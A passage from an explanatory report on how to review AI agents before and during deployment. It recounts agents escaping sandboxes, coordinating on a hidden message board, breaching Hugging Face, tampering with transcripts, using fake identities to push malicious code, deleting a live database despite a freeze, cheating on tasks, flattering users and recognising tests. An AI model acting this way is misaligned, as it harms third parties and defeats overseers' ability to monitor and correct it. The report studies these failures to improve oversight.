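The 3/n rule treats each task as one trial, but an agent often makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt is another chance to overstep its limits. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, adapts a formula from survival statistics to account for repeated attempts. An attempt can end the task in three main ways: the agent completes it properly, stops safely (for example by asking a person), or oversteps its limits. If the attempt doesn't end the task, the agent tries again.

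Let e be the chance that an attempt ends in overstepping, and h the chance that it ends the task in any way, both for an agent that is still working. The chance of overstepping within K attempts is then:

F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

For example, the chance that the agent oversteps on its third attempt is (1 − h)^2 × e, where (1 − h)^2 is the chance that the first two attempts don't end the task and e is the chance that the agent then oversteps. Adding up the chances of overstepping on each attempt from the first to the Kth gives the formula. The part in square brackets is the chance that the task ends within K attempts, and e/h is the share of endings in which the agent oversteps.

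In Bouke's example, the agent has ten attempts and never stops safely. If overstepping and completion each have a 1% chance per attempt, Bouke puts the probability of overstepping within ten attempts, F(10), at 0.092. If each has a 10% chance, F(10) is 0.446. With unlimited attempts, the probability would be 0.5 in both cases, but it approaches 0.5 in far fewer attempts in the second case. A test result obtained under one limit on attempts therefore doesn't carry over to another limit.

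The formula also applies to tasks that the agent can't complete, such as refunding a customer who has closed her card. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of overstepping and the agent never gives up. It would overstep in 9.6% of cases within ten attempts and in 63% within 100. If each attempt also had a 20% chance of ending with a referral to staff, the agent would overstep in 4.3% of cases within ten attempts, and in no more than 4.8% however many attempts it was allowed. Testers should therefore include impossible tasks and count how often the agent stops as well as how often it oversteps.

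Bouke splits e further, into the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Halving either chance halves e. The AI developer mostly influences the first through training, and the shop mostly controls the second through permissions.

Two assumptions behind the simple formula are often wrong. The first is that e and h are constant. An agent that has failed nine times may behave differently on the tenth attempt, especially if it knows the tenth is its last. The second, usually made when extending the formula to several agents, is that they act independently. If each of ten agents has a 9.2% chance of overstepping, the chance that at least one does so is about 62% if they act independently, but could be anywhere from 9.2% to 92% otherwise.

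Agents that can see one another's work do not act independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

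The refund agent works alone, but its notes on past cases might have a similar effect if it uses one badly decided claim as the precedent for the next. A test that starts with empty notes would miss this.

There is also little data to put into the formula, because none of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited reported everything needed to estimate it fully.

### When the trials don't resemble the work

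The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the agent will meet after release. Even small differences between the two can greatly change the failure rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester would therefore have reported a failure rate of 12% or 0.4%, depending on which instructions they happened to write.

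Instructions also change how agents handle money. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in 7.4% when it also had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. A shop that uses the older model with its own instructions can't assume that the 7.4% rate applies to its agent.

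Testing is also weak on long tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with the earlier conversation fixed, so the model produced only the final turn. This allows a clean comparison between two models but reveals little about mistakes that build up over many turns. The equivalent for the refund agent would be testing it on single emails when a determined customer may send ten.

### Models that recognise a test

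Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised this. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had listed such recognition among the reasons reliable testing before release had become harder.

Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by looking for references to the test in its written reasoning. The figures in this table come from the GPT-6 Astra system card. The first three are from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage.

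| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| A mix of models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

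The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in it than in GPT-6 Astra. He argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so. If he is right, all of these figures are too low.

A test can still be informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. When OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either model had shown signs of recognising the test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Recognition that appears in the written reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement, although silent recognition still might. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model recognised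 the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects that a test is simulated. GPT-6 Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it rightly judged to be fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence of danger in real use. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

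The shop can get around the problem more easily than an AI developer testing for catastrophes, because it can test the agent on real work. For 20 working days, the agent could read customers' actual emails and record what it would do, while staff make every decision. That would give about 3,000 refund decisions to compare with the staff's, enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1% if there were no failures. But the trial couldn't show how customers would respond to the agent, because it wouldn't send any replies.

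### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A realistic test can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which at least 500 million people used each week, according to Franzen's *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

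The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI put the updated model through its usual review before release. Its results on automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to it and said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process.

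OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trials had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

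A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped push the model towards flattery in training. With more users, the trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered. The shop could make the same mistake by judging the refund agent on customer satisfaction scores, which would favour an agent that pays every claim.

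OpenAI then changed its review in several ways:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, can block a launch, as safety risks already could.
- They can do so on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
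- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The second change is the most important and the hardest to apply. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, so it is unclear how many good releases the rule would delay. Still, waiting a few days for a closer look does much less harm than releasing a bad update to hundreds of millions of people.

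Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that, according to an OpenAI model designer, the update launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives) that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour. Reviewers therefore need to test the model and its instructions together, in the form that users will receive.

### Results that belong to one model

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, depended heavily on the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

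The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
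| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom models can't be due to chance, though the difference between the top two may well be. Knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict its results either, since the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A design that passed its review with one of these models could fail badly with another, even with the same diagram, tools and instructions.

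Cheating is hard to measure, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks, and software can reliably detect when an agent uses them. AISI uses a language model as its monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

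It is also uncertain how well a low cheating rate predicts other behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about serious ones. That seems reasonable, but a model that rarely cheats may still misbehave in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on the tracker, yet Mowshowitz notes that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. At the shop, an agent with that habit might tell a customer that her refund is on its way without mentioning that the bank has returned it.

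When the shop replaces its model, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero for every claim that depends on how the model behaves. The quickest way to begin the new review is to give the old and new versions the same past emails and have staff read each case where their decisions differ. If the two disagree on 12 of 1,000 emails, someone can read all 12 in an hour. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, so the shop also needs some fresh cases that staff have decided independently.

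Reviewers also have to update the tests. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the results to distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 11 weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a business that always moved to the newest model would need a new review four or five times a year.

### What tests of behaviour can't settle

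These tests all examine a model's behaviour. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that even very good behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested would produce the same results as a model that never had one, however many tests were run. In their view, laws and other official frameworks increasingly assume evidence of this sort, and they cite California's SB 53 as a case where independent evaluators lack the access needed to check the claims.

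The argument holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model hides it imperfectly, tests would sometimes expose it, so a clean result is some evidence that there is no hidden objective. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests had no chance of exposing it, a clean result would leave the estimate at 10%. With a 50% chance of exposing it, the estimate would fall to about 5%, and with a 90% chance, to about 1%.

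The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely tests are to expose a hidden objective, and nobody knows that likelihood for a new model. Models often detect that they are being tested, which is a reason to assume the likelihood is low. Researchers can estimate it for artificial cases by training a hidden objective into a model and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such exercise, in which teams that could examine the model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data.

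Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to have more evidence from inside the model. One source is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios of concealment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that error rate would be a problem for routine monitoring. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, probes would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive reply they caught. Probes also share a weakness with behavioural tests, because researchers develop them on known examples of deception and can't be sure that an unknown kind would look the same. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining models' internals are not yet mature enough to fill the gap in evidence alone.

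They also accept that tests of behaviour are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified changes. Tests can also prove that a model has a dangerous ability, since one success is enough. Most of the refund agent's safety case consists of narrow claims like these. For example, testers with enough emails can find out whether fluent and broken English lead to the same decision, because the results are visible.

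When a claim depends on something hidden, the shop can often replace it with one that doesn't. For example, it can't show that its model would never try to pay a fraudster, but it can test whether the payment software enforces its $5,000 limit.

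## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about review

The shop's staff can safely attack a copy of the refund agent because the copy can't move any money. An agent that can break into computers is harder to test safely, since one mistake in setting up the test can put other people's systems within its reach. In 2026 several AI developers and a British government institute made mistakes of this kind. From their accounts, we can ask what reviewers had checked beforehand and at what stage someone could have stopped the work.

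### The audit of 22 incidents

Bouke made the most careful count, searching for cases between January 2025 and late September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, beyond what its operator had approved. The audit includes a case only if a developer, an evaluator or a public body published a first-hand account.

Only one of the 22 incidents involved a product in use. Evaluations account for 12 and internal tests for six. In the remaining three, agents got through to public services from environments meant for training or evaluation. Two of the internal tests were deliberate experiments whose effects stayed inside the test. In the other 19 cases outside products, an agent's actions had effects beyond its limits although no customer was using it. A review that looks only at products before release would normally miss all 19.

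In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect, usually because the agent had some way to reach the internet. But people seldom write an incident report about an agent that tried something and failed, so nearly every report describes a case in which the environment allowed the effect. Bouke notes that the reports don't give the number of blocked attempts. The figure therefore can't show that loose permissions matter more than the model's behaviour.

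The audit is more informative about why agents overstepped. Six were working on tasks they couldn't complete within their limits, and in nine other cases the report doesn't show whether they could. In thirteen reports, the agent carried on when it might have stopped or asked for help. Only one records whether the agent had a way to stop. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A tester could have found that fault by trying the command once before the run.

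### What goes unreported

Only one of these cases comes from a product in use, but this doesn't show that products are safer than tests, because failures in products may be less likely to be found and reported. AI developers keep transcripts of what their agents do and can search them afterwards, whereas a shop whose agent has overpaid a few hundred customers may never notice, and has little reason to publish an account if it does.

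Even a developer that looks for incidents can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

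All four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. In one case, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

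Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Most of the events in Bouke's audit date from April to July 2026 and most of the disclosures from July to September, so the apparent surge partly reflects when companies started looking. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, but OpenAI didn't detect this until 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

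The 22 incidents are therefore a minimum, and they can't be used to rank companies, because a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. They are better evidence about particular decisions, especially where a developer has published a dated account.

### OpenAI's July evaluations

The largest incident began with an ordinary capability test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the most the models could do. It relied instead on running each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access.

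Removing the filters makes sense in a capability test, but the test then relies on a sandbox that has to withstand the same skill being measured. The models that do best on the test are therefore also the most likely to get out.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a detailed chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, given a task it could not complete, tried to get outside access and failed | No response on record |
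| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Around this time an internal team saw unauthorised access and an agent using an improvised message board | Did not halt the work |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | Took the service offline and closed the known flaws |
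| 7 July | | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Did not notice |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents | Stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

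By the time the agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, OpenAI had had two clear chances to stop them.

On 27 June, responders knew that the alert came from the evaluation and that the agents were communicating in a way nobody intended. In fairness to the on-call staff, an agent whose job is to find security flaws will often look suspicious to a security tool, even when the test is going as planned. But stopping the run would have lost some computing time and caused a delay, both minor compared with the possible harm.

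The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had just found that agents had taken over an internal service. They fixed the flaws the agents had used, but agents got out again by another route within about a day. The review before the restart evidently covered the damaged software much more thoroughly than the agents' reasons for attacking it. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board's significance at the time. Safety engineers would call this missing feedback, since the people with the authority to keep the evaluations closed lacked the information that would have made them do so.

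Axios judged in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A stricter release review would have made no difference because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. Lawyers also dispute whether European law covers such tests.

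### Impossible tasks and altered records

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to a combination of persistence, messages from other agents and tasks that they couldn't solve. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

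(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The ratio doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, because unsolved tasks are also the hardest and agents spend longest on them. It is still a good reason to check, before a test, that every task has a permitted solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI's training records also contained warning signs. When OpenAI reviewed them after the incident, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on, particularly when their usual tools were missing or broken. Some had earned rewards for doing so, which would have encouraged more of it.

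Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the benchmark.

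The agents put much of this effort into fooling an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI used no such scorer. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

The two investigations differ on how far the tampering succeeded. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all in small trials of the technique. The findings may concern different logs. Either way, a reviewer who accepts transcripts as evidence needs to know whether the agent could have changed them. Wijk and colleagues' remit excluded OpenAI's response, so they don't explain why the run continued after 27 June.

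OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its usual product safeguards would have helped a great deal. Using the instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the original setting. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These figures are preliminary, and OpenAI produced them already knowing what to look for.

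The incidents weaken the case for switching off every safeguard during capability tests. A developer that wants to measure a model's full ability has to remove the filters that block its answers, and may have to leave out instructions that restrain it. But it can keep a monitor that only alerts a person, because that doesn't affect the score.

### The restart and the second pause

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to Campus Technology, it then reviewed each training or testing job before letting it resume. Some jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to a more secure environment.

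This is a review gate at an unusual point, between one experiment and the next. Unlike the decision of 7 July, it applies new security requirements to each workload, whether or not agents have already exploited a flaw in it.

OpenAI's monitoring also now covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

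The 30-minute rule reverses the default that applied in June, when the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. If the rule had covered the 27 June alert, it would probably have stopped the evaluation, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

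The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent taking an information-search test sent queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. The company said it would not resume until it had confirmed the fix and made further attempts to break the system.

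Kahn concludes that the improvements OpenAI announced in August were insufficient, and as far as prevention goes, that is hard to dispute. OpenAI responded much better than it had in July. After a single agent contacted a chatbot, OpenAI published a report and paused its most important work within five days. One condition for resuming was a search for undiscovered flaws. But the September report may be incomplete. According to Kahn, the independent research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

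### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In the British case, nobody had to get past any isolation. The UK AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access on purpose.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations.

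| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

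The activity continued from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions during the test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, less capable models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A review at every change of model should prevent this mistake. AISI also had a recent reason to reconsider, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions.

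A gate before testing that required every test to be unable to reach outside systems would have caught the problem. The reviewer wouldn't have needed to predict fake identities or malicious code. AISI could have replied that the agents needed some access to download tools, and the reviewer and AISI might have agreed on a short list of permitted sites. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

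An ethical reviewer might have reached the same point from another direction, by asking who could be affected without having agreed to take part.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The full study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also attacked in many situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

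Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad test result by arguing that the model knew it was being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise describes the model's behaviour as concerning and acknowledges that its actions affected real people and organisations. The two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Until someone settles this, a reviewer can't treat the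 newer models' results as proof that they would leave a real maintainer alone.

### Replit and EchoLeak

Two product failures from 2025 are closer to what an ordinary business would face. The only product incident in Bouke's audit is the deletion of a production database in July 2025, which matches the case of Replit's coding agent. That agent deleted the live database during a change freeze. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to delete the database.

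STRIDE has covered this kind of loss since 1999, as tampering with a data store. An analyst looking only for attackers might have missed it, because the agent was supposed to have access and nobody had deceived it. OWASP's list of agent threats fits better because it includes misused tools and agents that misinterpret their goals. An STPA analyst would have listed "delete" as a command to examine, and the freeze is an obvious situation in which that command is unsafe. Any of these methods would have led to a permission that the software enforces.

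EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, counts as information disclosure under STRIDE and as goal hijacking under OWASP's Top 10. The assistant also fails Willison's check, because it combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted email and a way to send information out.

Microsoft's case is the more troubling of the two for supporters of threat modelling. The company has required a threat model for every new feature since 2004, yet it still released a product with the EchoLeak flaw. A team can evidently have a suitable threat category and still fail to apply it to the right path through the system. But EchoLeak is only one case, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many similar flaws its reviews have caught.

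### Where a review could have stopped each incident

The last column of the table below relies on hindsight, as did the judgements in Ng and colleagues' survey of 52 incidents. It lists the kind of review in which reviewers ask the relevant question, but a particular team might still have answered it incorrectly.

| Incident | What people assumed | Warning | Who could have stopped it | Review that could have caught it |
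|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Isolation would hold without other safeguards | Events in May, the alert of 27 June, the takeover found on 5 July | On-call staff; whoever approved the restart | A gate before the restart that covered the agents' behaviour; a monitor with a duty to pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The new network controls had no gaps | The July incident | The teams that cleared the workload | Attempts to break the controls before the restart |
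| AISI, July 2026 | Agents with internet access would keep to the exercise | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | The evaluation team | A new review of internet access for each model; ethical review of who was within reach |
| Anthropic's four cases | The partner's environment was offline | In January, a model's failed attempts to stop | Anthropic or its partner | A connection test from inside the environment |
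| Replit, July 2025 | The agent would obey a freeze | Models were known to ignore instructions | Replit's engineers | Threat modelling or hazard analysis at the design gate |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Safe components made a safe product | Prompt injection was a known attack | Microsoft's product team | Threat modelling of whole paths |

The two product failures are the kind that should be reviewed at the design gate, which is the focus of most published methods. In the other four rows, the time to review was just before a test or a restart, and the reviewer would have needed little knowledge of how models reason. For example, Anthropic's partner could have tried to open an ordinary web page from inside its environment. OpenAI's case is a partial exception because its sandbox would have passed that check. To catch the weakness, a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen if the isolation failed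 and who would notice.

The equivalent for the refund agent takes an afternoon. Before staff start trying to cheat the copy, an engineer should use its payment tool to request a refund and confirm with the real payment provider that nothing arrived. The head of customer service should also write down which results would end the trial, and name someone other than the engineer running the trial who can restart it.

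## Whether reviewers can change the decision

Naming someone to decide whether to restart achieves little if the shop can ignore her. In April 2025, some OpenAI testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Supporters of outside review blame cases like this on the company's interest in launching, and want reviewers who don't share it. Others reply that outsiders know too little about a system to find its serious faults. Both sides assume that a good review changes what people build, but researchers have rarely measured whether it does.

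### Influence as Stanford's researchers reported it

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which holds back grant money until researchers have dealt with a panel's concerns. The panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for more work on all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of which needed several rounds. In the end it supported every project.

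Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those whom the panel had asked for more work. All respondents were willing to go through it again. The share for all 35 projects would be between about 38% and 72%, depending on how many of the 12 that didn't answer had changed.

"Influenced" can also cover very different outcomes. The panel asked a team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room, which constrains the product itself. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. After some discussion, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, which mostly affects what other engineers read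 about the sensors.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics before the review, and that a few had applied to this grant programme because it included one. Self-reports are evidence that researchers found the process useful and didn't resent it, which matters because people look for ways around reviews they resent. They can't show what the researchers would have built without the review, but a university could find out by sending a random half of its proposals to the panel and later comparing the finished projects.

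### Concessions that disappeared

Comparing documents avoids the problem of self-reporting. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) did this with papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. ICLR reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The researchers found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and traced 446 of those to a later public version. They checked whether the authors had changed the part of the work that caused the concern.

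| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods or procedures, such as consent, data access or safety tests | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so there was a fair chance that nobody at the next conference would raise it.

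The 17% probably understates the effect of ethics flags, because the sample leaves out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned after a flag, but some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because it comes from comparing texts and Stanford's comes from asking people. Even so, different results are to be expected, because Stanford's panel saw projects before they began and controlled their funding, whereas ICLR's reviewers saw finished experiments and lost all influence once the conference rejected the paper.

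Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review and a rule requiring authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit. The shop could apply the same rule to the refund agent. If the agent's first approval depends on every refusal containing a link to staff, that condition should appear on the form for the next gate, where a new reviewer will see it.

### One protocol before twelve committees

A reviewer who can stop a project can also stop it for poor reasons. One way to check for this is to send the same proposal to several committees. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same plan to 12 British research ethics committees, whose members didn't know that other committees had received it.

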